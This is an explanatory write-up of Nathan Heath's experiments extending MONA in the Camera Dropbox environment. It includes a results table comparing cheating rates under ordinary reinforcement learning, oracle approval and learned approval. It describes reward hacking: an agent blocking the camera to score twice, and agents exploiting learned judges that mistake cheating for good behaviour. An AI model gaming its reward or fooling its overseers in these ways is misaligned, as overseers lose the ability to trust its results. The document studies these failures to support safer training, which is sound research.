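In the main Camera Dropbox tests, approval came from an oracle. The researchers had computed the best way to push in exactly one box and rated each action by how well it served that plan. A real designer would have to learn the approval signal. Nathan Heath tried this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, subtracting the predicted probability of cheating from that of intended behaviour:

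| Agent | Cheated | Behaved as intended | Did neither | Training steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% | about 1 million |
| MONA with an oracle | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | about 1 million |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% | 88.1% | 1,536 |

The top two rows come from results that the original researchers released, and the last comes from Heath's own experiments. Heath tried several approval models, horizons and training lengths, and none of the learned-approval runs showed frequent cheating.

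The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety because the agent had learned so little. It failed to get even one box into the hole as intended in 88% of cases, and Heath notes that an agent that can't do the task has few chances to cheat at it. Cheating also takes more moves than behaving well, since the agent has to block the camera before it scores twice, so a barely trained agent should find the intended behaviour first. Heath adds that the learned models may have been too weak for the agent to learn anything from them, good or bad.

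The comparison with ordinary training has the same problem. Its 91.5% figure comes from runs about 650 times as long, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary agent would have cheated after 1,536 steps. Heath also ran most settings only once and used simple classifiers as the approval models.

With longer training, the agent might learn the task properly, or it might find situations where the classifiers mistake cheating for good behaviour, as agents have done with other learned judges. MONA would not prevent the second outcome if a single action is enough to exploit the error. Heath's classifiers were also trained on data that identified which episodes involved cheating. Real overseers may lack that information, and MONA is meant for cases where nobody can tell. A stronger test would train the agent until it reliably completes the task, run ordinary training for just as long, and use an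 approval model whose training labels miss some of the cheating.
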